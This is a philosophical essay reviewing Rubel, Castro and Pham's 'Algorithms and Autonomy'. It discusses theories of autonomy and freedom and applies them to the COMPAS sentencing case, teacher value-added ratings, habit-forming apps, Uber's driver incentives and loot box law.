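# Rubel, Castro and Pham on Freedom, Agency and Information Technology

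## What do Rubel, Castro and Pham mean by autonomy and agency?

*Algorithms and Autonomy*, by Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, is a 2021 book on the ethics of automated decision systems. It covers software that scores, ranks or recommends within a larger human arrangement, such as a court, a school district, a video site or a ride-hailing company. When the book came out, Rubel was an associate professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Castro taught philosophy at Florida International University and Pham was a postdoctoral researcher at the California Institute of Technology. Rubel has since become director of Wisconsin's Information School, according to the podcast publisher New Books Network.

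Rubel, Castro and Pham agree with much of the earlier criticism of algorithmic systems as biased, unfair, harmful or secret, but think it leaves something out. Their central claim is that these systems matter morally because of how they affect people's autonomy. By autonomy they mean self-government, the ability to work out what matters to oneself and to run one's life accordingly. They do not judge the technologies as a whole, partly because the same tool can serve good and bad ends and partly because the tools change so quickly.

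The plan of the book follows from that claim. After two introductory chapters, chapters 3 and 4 are about what we owe to people who can govern themselves, first in how decision systems treat them and then in what information they get about those systems. Chapter 5, on freedom, is about the conditions people need to act as agents. It uses the account of autonomy from chapter 2 and some court cases from chapter 1. Chapter 6 continues the topic of chapter 5 with the question of when platforms may steer their users' beliefs for the users' own good. The rest of the argument is about the duties of citizens and of those who deploy algorithms.

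### The court cases

In February 2013 a man named Michael Vang, sitting in a stolen car, fired a shotgun twice into a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Soon after, Vang and Eric Loomis crashed the car into a snowbank and ran. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) report in *Introduction*, the book's first chapter, that Loomis maintained he had joined Vang only after the shooting. The state charged Loomis with five crimes, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser ones, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement dismissed the three most serious charges but allowed the judge to treat the alleged facts behind them as true at sentencing.

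The judge ordered a presentence report, which included scores from COMPAS, a proprietary risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses facts about a defendant, such as prior arrests, housing, employment, substance abuse and criminal associates, to produce bar charts of risk. Loomis scored as high risk on all three scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores are not suitable for deciding how severe a sentence should be. The prosecution urged the court to use the scores anyway, and the court referred to them when it gave Loomis two consecutive prison terms, totalling sixteen and a half years according to the book.

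The usual complaints fit Loomis badly, and that is why the authors chose him. He had a violent record and had accepted that the court could hold the shooting against him, so he may well have received the same sentence without COMPAS. He is White, while the worry about racial disparity in COMPAS concerns Black defendants. Rubel and colleagues nonetheless hold that the use of the tool wronged him, and they want a theory that can explain how. (Rubel has a personal connection to the case. In the book's acknowledgments Rubel and colleagues note that Ann Walsh Bradley, who wrote the Loomis opinion, was a mentor of his, and that this does not affect the analysis.)

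The teachers' cases involve value-added models, statistical tools meant to isolate how much an individual teacher contributed to students' test results. Tennessee began requiring them in 2010, and one system the legislature endorsed was TVAAS, from the software company SAS. About half of the teachers taught subjects that TVAAS did not test, so the state rated them partly on the average performance of all students in their school across all tested subjects. Teresa Wagner taught physical education and Jennifer Braeuner taught art, and both consistently got excellent marks from classroom observers. In 2013–14 their schools' averages dropped from the best possible score to the worst, which lowered both teachers' overall ratings to middling. Wagner lost a performance bonus, and Braeuner could not be considered for tenure. A court rejected their equal protection claim under the rational basis test,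 which requires only that a rule be rationally related to a legitimate government purpose.

Houston's school district adopted a similar SAS product, EVAAS, in 2012, aiming to remove 85 percent of the teachers whose EVAAS ratings were "ineffective". In the first three years it removed between 20 and 25 percent of them, and a court found that the scores were the only basis for doing so. Because SAS kept the method secret, teachers had no meaningful way to check their own scores. The district also refused to fix clerical errors. Each score depended on all the others, so a single correction meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district and might change everyone else's results. The court held that this infringed the teachers' procedural due process rights, but not their substantive ones.

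### Autonomy from the inside and from the outside

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, explain autonomy by describing how people lose it. An employer can get unpaid hours out of an employee by threatening dismissal, or by lying that the company will fail without them. In a subtler case, an employer values an employee's work so much that he keeps promoting others instead, until the employee comes to think that management jobs are not very attractive anyway. This employee is doing what they prefer, and nobody has threatened or lied to them, but the way they came to have that preference undermines their autonomy.

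They also distinguish local autonomy, which covers particular decisions, from global autonomy, which covers the course of a life. A woman whose family dictates her duties but lets her carry them out as she likes has a good deal of local autonomy but little global autonomy.

Autonomy takes more than doing what one wants. The philosopher John Christman gives two conditions for it, which he regards as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The first is competence. A person must have some basic values and be able to form effective intentions based on them and reflect on them critically. The second is authenticity. A person meets this condition if they would not feel alienated from their values if they reflected at length, in a range of circumstances and without distortion, on those values and how they came to hold them. That is, they could still fit the values into an acceptable story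 of who they are over time. Christman's account is procedural, meaning that it restricts how a person relates to their values but not what those values may be. Social history matters because a person's upbringing is part of what they must reflect on, but the test itself considers only the person's psychology.

Marina Oshana thinks that passing Christman's test cannot be enough for autonomy. One of her examples is the "angel of the house", a woman who chooses a subservient marriage and values it. She has no say in major family decisions, and she has not developed the skills or connections that would let her leave. Oshana stipulates that the woman has reflected on her values, finds the life wholly gratifying, and did not acquire her values under conditions that taught her she was inferior. The woman passes Christman's test, but Oshana says she is not autonomous, because other people have the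 power to run her life. It makes no difference that she chose this arrangement herself.

Oshana also describes a reverse case, the "would-be surrendered woman", who has money, education and a successful career but wishes she lived like the angel of the house. Her life conflicts with her deepest values, so she fails the authenticity condition. Oshana counts her as autonomous because her circumstances leave her in charge of her life.

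The angel of the house lacks substantive independence. This involves basic security, enough financial self-sufficiency that others cannot use money to control a person, freedom to hold unpopular values without reprisal, and protection from misinformation that would reduce a person's control over their life. Rubel, Castro and Pham illustrate the idea with New York City's stop-and-frisk program, under which police made over 4.4 million street stops from 2004 through 2012. Each stop was usually brief, but officers often lacked adequate grounds, more than 80 percent of those stopped were Black or Hispanic, and 98.5 percent of frisks turned up no weapon. Living with the constant possibility of being stopped on an officer's whim reduced residents' independence more than the lost time did.

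Rubel and colleagues decline to choose between Christman and Oshana. They are not trying to produce a new theory of autonomy, and they argue that mostly the same things count as wrong on both accounts. Both philosophers would say that a woman raised to accept oppression lacks autonomy, Oshana because her circumstances give her no room to act otherwise, and Christman because she would probably feel alienated if she reflected on how she came by her values. They agree that someone has wronged her and that her lack of autonomy helps explain why. Rubel and colleagues think that even when Christman and Oshana disagree about whether a person is autonomous, they can agree on which facts matter morally.

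The combined view requires both procedural independence, which covers competence and some degree of authenticity, and substantive independence, which covers the social and material circumstances that Oshana describes. Rubel, Castro and Pham say that authenticity is neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy, but they treat it as evidence. If a person would feel alienated from their preferences on reflection, that is a reason to suspect that something has compromised their autonomy, though other facts can defeat the suspicion, as in the case of the would-be surrendered woman.

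They may not keep to this view. In chapter 5 they write that autonomy requires a person's beliefs, preferences, desires and values to be authentic, which sounds like a condition of autonomy rather than evidence of it. We can reconcile the two statements by taking chapter 5 to describe autonomy in its fullest form, and chapter 2 to describe what we may infer from a particular case of alienation. The difference matters if, for example, an app gives its users desires that they would disown on reflection. On the chapter 2 view, this makes it likely, but not certain, that their autonomy has suffered.

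Feminist philosophers have objected that the ideal of autonomy pictures people as isolated and hyperrational. Rubel, Castro and Pham accept this criticism of older theories but reply that both of their own models already treat people as social beings. Business partners, for example, can rely on each other without losing their substantive independence. Dependence undermines it only when it lets others make arbitrary demands or stop a person from acting for their own reasons.

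### Two forms of agency

Agency is broader than autonomy, since a person can act, decide and plan without governing themselves in the sense just described. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) distinguish two forms of agency in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*. Practical agency is making decisions, forming plans and carrying them out. Cognitive agency is control over one's own attitudes, which a person exercises by considering what to believe and value. They take the idea of cognitive agency from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who contrasts deciding whether to do something with deciding whether to believe something.

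A case from chapter 4 of the book shows why one of the two can be at stake without the other. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident had left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. Her apartment complex used a screening product that flagged a disqualifying criminal record, and the manager turned him down. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime, and the report gave no details of the supposed offense. If Arroyo had received an explanation in time, she could have contested the decision, which is a matter of practical agency. Rubel, Castro and Pham think she had a claim to an explanation even if it came too late to use, because without one she could not make sense of what had happened to her family.

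In chapter 5 they decline to draw an exact line between agency and autonomy. Their argument does not depend on one, because they go on to argue that a shortfall in either makes a person less free.

### Is autonomy doing the work?

Rubel, Castro and Pham use a moral principle, the Reasonable Endorsement Test, to get from the value of autonomy to verdicts on COMPAS or TVAAS. The test holds that an action is permissible only if it is allowed by principles that everyone subject to the action could reasonably endorse. Whether people could reasonably endorse an algorithmic system depends on how reliable it is, whether it evaluates them by factors they are responsible for, how high the stakes are, and whether it places an unjustified relative burden on some of them.

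The philosopher Scott Hill objected in 2024 that the argument rests on those four considerations, and that nothing about them is special to autonomy. Wagner's rating was an unreliable measure of her teaching, it reflected tests in subjects she did not teach, and money depended on it. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their outcomes, will expect bad results from running schools this way, and a virtue ethicist, who judges actions by the character they express and cultivate, will find no virtue in it. Hill says the same about COMPAS, and adds that common sense agrees. He therefore proposes to replace Rubel, Castro and Pham's test with convergence, on which using an algorithm is wrong if every plausible moral theory and ordinary moral judgment condemn it.

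Hill also thinks the test is false as a general account of morality. He imagines an AI that looks after the few survivors of a nuclear war. It treats them well, but its makers programmed it to value moral disagreement, and it will torture and kill the survivors if they ever all endorse the same moral principle. Surely it is still morally permissible for one survivor to hug another. But the survivors could not all reasonably endorse any principle that permits hugging, because the AI would then torture and kill them.

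I think the example is less damaging than it looks. A defender can reply that the AI gives the survivors a reason to avoid *holding* the principle, not a reason to object to what it permits. None of them has a complaint against hugging. This reply requires a narrower reading of "reasonably endorse" than the test's wording suggests. Hill himself allows that a principle with strange counterexamples can still work well in ordinary cases, just as general relativity works for planets but not for very small particles.

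The convergence argument is a more serious objection, but it is also more favorable to the project. Rubel and colleagues openly assume that autonomy is valuable and don't defend that assumption against consequentialists or virtue ethicists. They say that a reader who rejects it will probably find the project unpersuasive. If Hill is right, they concede too much, because such a reader could still accept their verdicts on the court cases. But their further claim that these problems are fundamentally about autonomy would be weaker.

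Rubel, Castro and Pham can use Loomis's case to defend that claim. Suppose he received the same sentence he would have received anyway. A consequentialist can still condemn sentencing with COMPAS for its effects across many defendants. It is harder for the consequentialist to explain how the practice wronged *Loomis*, who ended up no worse off, which is the puzzle they began with.

Hill discusses the court cases but not Chapter 5, on freedom, and his argument applies to that chapter only in part. In the court cases, one can say what is wrong with the algorithm (it is inaccurate, or it penalizes people for other people's test scores) without mentioning self-government. Chapter 5 mostly lacks such neutral descriptions. There, Rubel, Castro and Pham object that a platform gives people desires that are not their own, or takes advantage of the limits of their understanding, and these objections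 are already about autonomy and agency. A consequentialist can still adopt them by counting autonomy as part of a good life, or as a usual means to one. But a consequentialist who counts only satisfaction has no objection if a user is content with a habit that an app has engineered and is no worse off for it by any other measure. Rubel, Castro and Pham may still object, depending on what the user would think after reflecting on where the habit came from.

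## What does a person need in order to be free?

Rubel and colleagues admit that they could have criticized digital platforms in terms of autonomy alone. They bring in freedom because it is, on many views, a basic good, and they want to connect their criticisms to it, so they need an account of what it is. They start with negative freedom, the absence of interference or external constraint, and grant that it sometimes matters more than anything else. A kidnapping victim, for example, has more urgent concerns than the details of self-government. But someone can have plenty of negative freedom and still be unfree, and they give three examples in chapter 5 to show how.

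### Two voters

In one example, a regime lets a woman vote only with her husband's permission, which he gives. Nobody coerces her or stands in her way, so she has negative freedom, but her husband could have refused. Rubel and colleagues take this to support the republican conception of freedom, on which a person is unfree if someone else has arbitrary power to interfere with them, whether or not that power is used. Philip Pettit, a leading defender of this conception, requires interference to be "robustly" absent, meaning that it would stay absent however friendly or hostile other people were. The woman's case fails this test because she would lose her vote if her husband turned against her.

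Another voter uses a wheelchair and needs nobody's approval. The polling place has stairs but no ramp, and there is no other way to cast a ballot. This voter is not under anyone's power but still cannot vote, so the authors conclude that republican freedom is not enough either. The voter lacks positive freedom, the effective ability to govern oneself and pursue one's interests.

The example of the stairs is less clear-cut than that of the husband. Rubel, Castro and Pham concede in a footnote that stairs do physically prevent the person from voting, and that the line between negative and positive freedom is blurry. How blurry it is depends on what counts as a constraint. Christman (2025), in *Reconceiving Freedom from the Shadows of Slavery*, notes that some accounts of negative freedom count any external physical obstacle, while others count only obstacles that people put there, and philosophers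 disagree about whether they must have done so intentionally. The stairs count as a constraint unless intention is required.

Pettit may also be better able to account for this voter than Rubel, Castro and Pham allow. They quote him as denying that a person's resources must be present across variations in their skills, the natural environment or the structure of society. It is enough, he writes, "that you actually have such assets available". The voter at the foot of the stairs does not have them available. On a natural reading, then, Pettit can agree that this person is not free to vote, and disagrees only about whether the ramp must be guaranteed. However, the passage does not help explain how people come to want what they want.

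### The insular community

Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a person who grows up in a religious community with narrow precepts and highly gendered roles, where the leaders restrict access to information. By adulthood, this person has absorbed the community's standards, including its view of what options a person ought to have. Nobody would stop them from leaving, and they may have the money to leave, but they don't want to. Rubel and colleagues think this person still lacks freedom in an important sense, because their preferences formed in response to oppressive conditions.

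The example is meant to challenge Gerald MacCallum's proposal, which easily accounts for the wheelchair user. In *Negative and Positive Freedom* (1967), MacCallum denied that there are two fundamentally different kinds of freedom. He argued that freedom is always a relation among a person, a constraint, and something the person might do or become, so every claim about freedom has the form "x is free (or not) from y to do or become z". For example, the wheelchair user is not free from the stairs to vote, and an addict may not be free from the addiction to live as they would prefer on reflection.

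The member of the community counts as free under this formula, because they want to live a devout life and nothing prevents them from doing so. Rubel, Castro and Pham find it odd to call such a person free without qualification. The formula takes the person's goals as given, and the problem here is how the person came to have them.

A defender of MacCallum can reply that we have filled in the formula badly. If z is "work out one's own view of how to live" and y is the leaders' control over information, the formula gives the result that Rubel, Castro and Pham want. So the formula can handle the example, but it gives opposite answers depending on which z we choose, and it offers no guidance about the choice. Christman complains similarly that the formula hides a great deal until someone spells out its terms. A judge who brings down a gavel to end a trial needs many things to be in place that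 a person who merely lowers an arm does not. Rubel, Castro and Pham need only this weaker criticism, because they are offering a view about which goals and constraints matter.

### Quality of agency and ecological non-domination

Rubel, Castro and Pham take their view from John Christman, who was defending positive freedom against Eric Nelson. In *Liberty: One Concept Too Many?* (2005), Nelson discussed the idea that freedom as self-mastery is really negative freedom, since it is the absence of internal impediments such as unruly passions. Christman replied in *Saving Positive Freedom* (2005) that Nelson had confused a conceptual dispute with a moral or political one, and that autonomy is a distinctively positive notion. In *Defending Isaiah Berlin's Distinctions between Negative and Positive Freedoms*, Dimova-Cookson quotes him as saying that freedom as quality of agency is "different, conceptually,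 from seeing it as an absence ...".

Quality of agency is how effective a person is as an agent, including how they formed their values. Rubel and colleagues say it depends on whether the person's beliefs and desires are authentic, whether the person acquired them competently while enough alternatives were open, whether social and political institutions support them, and whether the person has the means to act on them. The member of the insular community, for example, never had enough alternatives. Rubel and colleagues also say that an addict rich enough to sustain the habit forever is not very effective as an agent, despite being able to satisfy every craving. They cite Eric Clapton, who estimated that he was spending $16,000 a week in his worst periods.

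Garnett observes in *Unity and Disunity in the Positive Tradition* that philosophers use "positive freedom" for several seemingly distinct goods, including having options that one can actually exercise and governing oneself psychologically. A ramp would give the wheelchair user the missing option, but the member of the community lacks psychological self-government, which is much harder to supply.

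Rubel used quality of agency in earlier work on libraries. A patron who borrows a Kindle book through a library has to let Amazon track the loan. In *Libraries, Electronic Resources, and Privacy*, Rubel (2014) points out that this does not stop anyone from reading. Negative freedom therefore cannot explain why librarians treat privacy as part of intellectual freedom, unless the tracking leads to some further obstacle. He concludes that a person is free only if they act autonomously. In the book, he and his coauthors require only an *adequate* degree of autonomy and agency, a less demanding standard, and they add the republican requirement.

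Rubel, Castro and Pham hold that freedom requires what they call ecological non-domination. A person has it if nobody dominates them and the quality of their agency is adequate. It is "ecological" because it depends on facts about both the person and their environment.

The Russian oligarchs show why good resources are not enough to make a person free. They can buy football clubs, superyachts and former royal estates, which Rubel and colleagues describe as unfettered positive freedom, but their safety depends on staying in favor with the regime. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's company Yukos came to control a sizable share of Russia's oil. After a power struggle with the government, he spent nearly a decade in prison on fraud charges that Rubel and colleagues call trumped-up. The authorities also put Vladimir Yevtushenkov, chairman of the country's biggest telecom, under house arrest on suspicion of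 money laundering. Even an oligarch who never gets into trouble depends on the regime's favor, just as the woman whose husband lets her vote depends on his permission.

The authors suggest that even Vladimir Putin is dominated to some extent, since his wealth and safety require at least minimal cooperation from the oligarchs. This stretches the idea of domination, because anyone would be in danger if enough other people turned on them at once, and by this standard nobody is free of it. The authors hedge by writing that interference is "perhaps not robustly absent" in Putin's case, but they don't say how much exposure to other people is too much.

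### Why call unfreedom bad instead of calling freedom good?

The oligarchs also raise a question about the value of freedom, because they have long used theirs to dominate others. Their case fits a suggestion by John Danaher, who argues in *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* that algorithmic governance can both emancipate and enslave people. He suggests that freedom is an "axiological catalyst", meaning that it makes good things better and bad things worse. Rubel and colleagues think that even this is too strong, because of the paradox of choice. A very large or finely differentiated set of options can produce anxiety and stress instead of satisfaction, so more freedom can make a good thing worse, even though people often believe that more options are better.

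They conclude that nobody can coherently explain freedom as intrinsically good, and instead defend a claim about unfreedom, that shortfalls in self-government and instances of domination are *prima facie* bad. These count against whatever brings them about, but other considerations can outweigh them. For example, a public health mandate may be justified even though it restricts people, and human rights may outweigh the freedom of oppressors. They focus on unfreedom partly because it is easier to see what is objectionable about a particular loss of freedom than to work out how far freedom in general should extend.

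The conclusion is more plausible than the argument for it. Something can be good in itself and still have bad effects. Wall, for example, assumes in *Autonomy and Options* that autonomy is an element of well-being, with qualifications. And the paradox of choice concerns the number of options, while quality of agency requires only an adequate range. A shopper choosing among two hundred phone plans need not be freer, in Rubel, Castro and Pham's sense, than one choosing among five.

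But this also suggests a better reason for stating the claim as they do, in terms of shortfalls. If people need enough freedom rather than as much as possible, we should expect losses below that level to matter a lot and gains above it to matter little.

### Berlin and the true self

Isaiah Berlin's 1958 essay made the contrast between negative and positive freedom famous, and warned that the idea of positive freedom could be misused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains the warning with a smoker who is driving to the tobacconist's and will probably miss an important appointment as a result. We might say she is divided between a self that wants cigarettes and a more rational self that wants to keep the appointment, and call the more rational one her true self. We might then add that some people are more rational than others, and may know better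 than she does what her true self wants. If they force her to do it, they can claim to be liberating her. Berlin thought this reasoning allowed rulers to "bully, oppress, torture" people on behalf of their real selves.

The example of the insular community seems to encourage this reasoning. Rubel and colleagues say that its member may be unable even to recognize what has gone wrong with their agency, so somebody else would have to recognize it for them. Rubel and colleagues see the danger and insist that the example is hypothetical and does not justify any inference about authenticity or "false consciousness" (people's failure to see their own real interests) in actual cases. This disclaimer can't do much by itself, because a theory of freedom is not much use if we may never apply it to actual people, and they later apply theirs to Uber drivers.

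Christman has a better defense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For him, positive freedom depends on how a person formed their desires, not on what those desires are. A Muslim woman who says she accepts her family's fundamentalist doctrines is unfree if others indoctrinated or deceived her, but free if she knew of other reasonable options and weighed them rationally, even if she prefers a subservient life. On this view, forcing her to live differently could never make her freer.

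Rubel and colleagues mostly follow him, and write that a free person's values must have formed "without undue influence". But they also say that an oppressive upbringing may keep people from developing "reasonable sets of values and preferences". If "reasonable" describes the values and not the process that formed them, somebody has to decide which values qualify, which raises Berlin's worry again.

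The requirement of non-domination gives them some further protection. An official with discretion to free people from their own preferences would have the same sort of power as the husband has over his wife's vote, so the official could not make anyone free in the authors' sense.

A milder worry is that a state promoting autonomy as Christman understands it might spend tax money on education or on keeping a variety of options available, which some liberals would call paternalistic. The authors accept something similar, since they support regulation that nudges users to be self-critical about their own agency. Berlin might not have minded much. Dimova-Cookson points out that he later criticized the political consequences of positive freedom rather than the idea itself, and thought negative freedom had bad consequences too, such as uncontrolled markets.

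### Garnett on inner freedom

Garnett (2017), in *Agency and Inner Freedom*, asks how aspects of a person can make that person unfree. His main example is Jane, who desperately wants to stay sober but always gives in to her urge to drink. Garnett rejects philosophers' common explanation that Jane is unfree because the urge is not truly her own. If the urge is alien to Jane, it is an external obstacle, like a locked door, and we have not explained how her own motives can make her unfree. If the urge is hers, we need some other reason to call it a constraint, since wanting to keep reading a book does not prevent a person from leaving the room.

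The original problem remains even if desires can be more or less one's own, as Rubel and colleagues suggest when they say that authenticity is not all-or-nothing. Garnett explains why with the example of someone walking through mud. When we say that the mud partly constrains them, we mean that it completely prevents some ways of stepping forward, such as stepping briskly, but not others. If Jane's urge is 80 percent alien to her, we still have to say how alien a desire must be to count as a constraint.

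He makes a similar point about self-government. A city that cannot stop some fishermen from breaking its treaties fails to govern *itself* only if the fishermen belong to the city. Likewise, Jane fails to govern herself only if the urge belongs to her.

When someone else is in control, Garnett looks to the history of a person's desire to explain why they are unfree. If a hypnotist makes someone want to eat a lemon, the desire may be entirely that person's own, but they are under the hypnotist's control when they act on it.

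Garnett means his argument to cover every theory of what makes a desire one's own, including historical ones like Christman's, so it applies to Rubel and colleagues. They can avoid part of it because quality of agency is not supposed to be an absence of obstacles, so they need not call an inauthentic desire an obstacle. But they also say that inauthentic action is not self-governed, and the case of the fishermen makes that claim harder to explain.

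Garnett's account of the lemon explains the insular community better than an appeal to authenticity does. A member might still identify with the community's values after long reflection. On Garnett's view, this person can still be unfree because the leaders controlled the conditions in which those values formed. Rubel, Castro and Pham could accept this explanation without giving up much. They would have to treat alienation as a symptom of unfreedom rather than what unfreedom consists in, which is close to what they say about authenticity in chapter 2.

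This would have two drawbacks. Their two conditions would overlap more than they suggest, since a person whose desires are used by someone else to control them is, in a broad sense, under that person's power. They would also need a separate account of the rich addict, whose cravings nobody implanted. Garnett mentions some candidates, such as the abnormal strength of a desire or its failure to respond to reasons.

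### Were Loomis and the teachers less free?

Rubel and colleagues ask whether Eric Loomis and the teachers have a complaint specifically about freedom. They find it hard to make one for Loomis. The COMPAS scores did not affect the authenticity of his desires. He could argue that the system's secrecy exploited the limits of his agency, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that most of the information behind his scores was either static or under his control. The court certainly restricted his freedom, but he probably received the same sentence he would have otherwise, and the authors doubt that the court dominated him "in a way that defies sensible criminal justice".

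The point that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the scores cannot support this verdict. The woman whose husband lets her vote also gets the result she would have had without his power over her, and Rubel, Castro and Pham call her unfree. They say much the same about stop-and-frisk in chapter 2. If unused arbitrary power makes people unfree, then Loomis's freedom depends on whether the court had arbitrary power over him, not on whether the scores changed his sentence.

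The authors would do better to appeal to the legal limits on courts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit holds that interference does not dominate a person if republican institutions constrain it to track that person's interests. Judges must sentence within the law, and higher courts can review their decisions, as one did for Loomis. This defense would work even if COMPAS had added years to his sentence.

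It works less well for the scores themselves. COMPAS is proprietary, so Loomis could not examine how it weighed the facts about him, and to that extent he could not contest the judge's reliance on it. Perhaps this did not amount to domination, given the warning in the presentence report and the other information the judge had. Or perhaps it was a minor kind of domination that other considerations outweighed, since Rubel, Castro and Pham deny only that Loomis suffered a "morally objectionable" affront to his freedom. Either answer would need an argument, which they do not give.

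Rubel, Castro and Pham find the teachers' complaint more persuasive. The secret scoring system had no independent oversight, and its results were fragile and could not be reproduced. If the teachers had understood the system, they could have anticipated their problems and prepared to challenge the results with future employers, or campaigned against it in terms the public could follow. Instead, they had no choice but to sue. Rubel and colleagues say that to the extent that suing technology companies is prohibitively expensive for individuals like Teresa Wagner and Jennifer Braeuner, it is a source of domination and an objectionable affront to freedom.

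But a teacher who cannot afford a lawyer lacks the means to sue, which is not domination in itself. That teacher is more like the voter at the foot of the stairs than the woman who needs her husband's permission. The main problem was also with public authorities rather than technology companies. Public authorities used the scores to withhold a bonus or remove a teacher, and equal protection and due process are claims against the government.

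Cost matters to domination indirectly. Houston's school district could remove teachers based on scores they had no meaningful way to verify. A lawsuit is one way to limit such a power, so the power is more arbitrary if teachers cannot afford to sue. In that case the district, rather than the cost, dominates the teachers, and the legal fees help maintain its dominance.

In *Freedom as Non-Constraint*, according to Christopher Woodard's 2025 review, George Rainbolt treats being unable to do something, or finding it difficult, as one kind of unfreedom and being dominated as another. Rubel and colleagues can say the same without changing their theory, because quality of agency already includes having the means to act. On this view, the teachers have two separate complaints, one about the expense of suing and one about the district's power. A legal aid fund would have helped with the expense,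 but it would not have let a teacher check her score before the district acted on it.

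## How do digital platforms make people less free?

Unlike Loomis and the teachers, most of the people in the middle of chapter 5 chose to deal with an algorithm. They installed a language app, signed up to drive, clicked "I agree" or let the next video play. Rubel and colleagues argue that platforms can still make such people less free, through three kinds of challenge. Affective challenges work through feelings such as fear, anger and craving, and threaten the authenticity of a person's desires. Deliberative challenges exploit the limits of what people can understand, which undermines their competence. Social challenges come from an environment full of other people's fears and mistakes, and threaten substantive independence.

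### Engineered habits

If feelings influence everything people do, there may be no separate core of authentic attitudes for an app to corrupt. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge this worry and answer it with extreme cases. About 3 percent of American drivers a year deliberately run into another car out of anger, and several people have died of exhaustion after playing a computer game for days in an internet cafe. It is hard to believe that these people authentically wanted to do these things. But these cases don't tell us how to judge an app that takes up ten minutes a day.

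Rubel, Castro and Pham use Nir Eyal's *Hooked*, a guide to building habit-forming products, to explain the mechanism. Eyal's method starts with a trigger, such as a push notification, which the user must notice at least long enough to dismiss. The designer then gets the user to act by making them anticipate a reward. The reward has to vary unpredictably, because people lose interest in rewards they can foresee. Finally, the user makes some investment in the product, which gives them a reason to come back. Casinos use the same kind of conditioning, although they measure success in money and app developers measure it in clicks, views and watch time.

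Duolingo, the language-learning app, follows all four steps. A lapsed user may receive a picture of the app's mascot crying, with a warning that it will "eat a poison loaf of bread" and that a funeral invitation will follow. Badges appear at the end of some rounds but not others. Skills decay without practice, and users can spend real money on premium avatars. Rubel and colleagues conclude that Duolingo undermines its users' autonomy and limits their freedom, but that few people mind, because they value learning a language. The app serves their global autonomy, though not quite their local autonomy.

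Rubel, Castro and Pham may be too hard on Duolingo. Many people who install it know that they won't practice unless it pesters them, and someone who sets an alarm clock doesn't lose autonomy when it rings. Their criticism is more convincing for a user who repeats easy lessons to collect badges long after they have stopped learning any Spanish, since that user might well reject the habit on reflection.

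### Chasing platinum

Rubel and colleagues find the same techniques more troubling in the workplace, and their main example is Uber. They have no serious objection to two of the app's default settings that keep drivers on the road, as long as Uber doesn't covertly reset them. One reminds drivers of their goals, and the other lines up the next passenger before the current ride ends. Uber presumably chose these defaults because they lead drivers to accept more rides, but a driver who wants to earn a certain amount before going home may like them too, and can see what they do.

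Rubel, Castro and Pham object to the "boost" system that Uber introduced in 2016. Drivers who complete enough rides in one week automatically get higher "surge" rates afterward, in tiers from Bronze to Platinum. One driver said that on some days off from work he drank "coffee upon coffee" and completed 94 rides in essentially three days. He thought about 90 or 95 rides earned platinum status, "and then basically you're always chasing platinum". According to Rubel and colleagues, the system exists to put drivers in this state, so their actions are not authentic.

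This driver wanted platinum status, and presumably the money that came with it. Whether that desire was authentic depends on how he would see it after sustained and undistorted reflection. He acquired it because Uber set up the tiers, but salespeople come to want bonuses in much the same way, so its origin does not settle the matter. We have to imagine him rested and clearly understanding how and why Uber designed the system. He might feel that he had betrayed things he cares about more, such as his health. Or he might think that he had put his days off to good use and would do it again. Only the first reaction is alienation, and on the view in chapter 2, even that would be evidence, but not proof, of a loss of autonomy.

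Rubel and colleagues mostly skip this exercise. They conclude that the driver's action was inauthentic because he was in an "affectively compromised" state, but a runner in the last mile of a marathon is in a compromised state too. Their worry about people who must protect their "basic livelihood" may not apply to him either, since he seems to have had another job. The tiers are a poor example of a variable reward, because a driver earns them by completing a set number of rides. They are closer to Eyal's investment step. Surge pricing is the unpredictable part, since drivers could accept a ride without knowing whether they would get the surge rate.

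The interview comes from *The Uber Workplace in Washington, D.C.*, a report by Wells and colleagues at Georgetown University. They spoke to 40 drivers, whom they found on online forums and in places like airport parking lots, according to Mobility Lab. This sample can't show how common the driver's experience was. About half of the drivers mentioned the stress of chasing surges or platinum, but half would recommend the job to a friend, and 45 percent planned to keep driving for at least six months. We can't infer from these answers what the drivers would think on reflection, because people can feel stressed by their own goals and can stay in a job they resent when they have nothing better.

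Drivers are also less passive than the comparison with Skinner's conditioning experiments suggests. *Gamification and work games* (Vasudevan and Chan, 2022) cites research in which gig workers resist gamified management by inventing their own games. A driver who knowingly uses Uber's targets for their own ends is not simply responding to a stimulus.

### Loot boxes and the law

To address affective challenges, Rubel and colleagues propose regulating loot boxes, which would not help this driver. Loot boxes are video game purchases with randomized contents. They resemble slot machines, and games that sell them depend on a few very heavy spenders. In one survey, about 0.15 percent of mobile users made roughly half of all in-app purchases in "freemium" games. Rubel and colleagues wrote in 2021 that authorities in Belgium and the Netherlands had banned loot boxes completely.

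The Dutch position changed a year later, in March 2022, when the country's highest administrative court ruled that the player packs in Electronic Arts' FIFA games did not break gambling law. *Paid video game loot boxes are not gambling* explains that the court held that the packs were not a separate game, so they could not be assessed on their own as a game of chance. Six Dutch parties responded with a motion for stricter rules and possibly a ban, according to Clifford Chance's *The ultimate loot drop* (2022). Austria's Supreme Court ruled similarly in December 2025, in a case where the player had spent about €20,000 (Esports Legal News, 2026). But DLA Piper's *Supreme Court shifts the playing field* (2026) stresses that the Austrian ruling covers only packs like these, and that other loot boxes could still count as gambling.

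Gambling law does not address Rubel, Castro and Pham's complaint well. Whether a random purchase belongs to a game of skill makes no difference to a player's autonomy, and players may find such purchases harder to resist in a game they already love. Consumer law comes closer to the problem, and legislators have been moving toward it, at least for children. Brazil's ban on loot boxes for under-18s took effect in March 2026, according to Wccftech's *Brazil's President Signs Ban On Loot Boxes Aimed at U-18s Into Law* (2025). In the United States, no federal or state statute expressly classed loot boxes as gambling as of March 2026, according to Hoppe's *How Does US Consumer Protection Law Apply to Video Game Loot Boxes* (2026).

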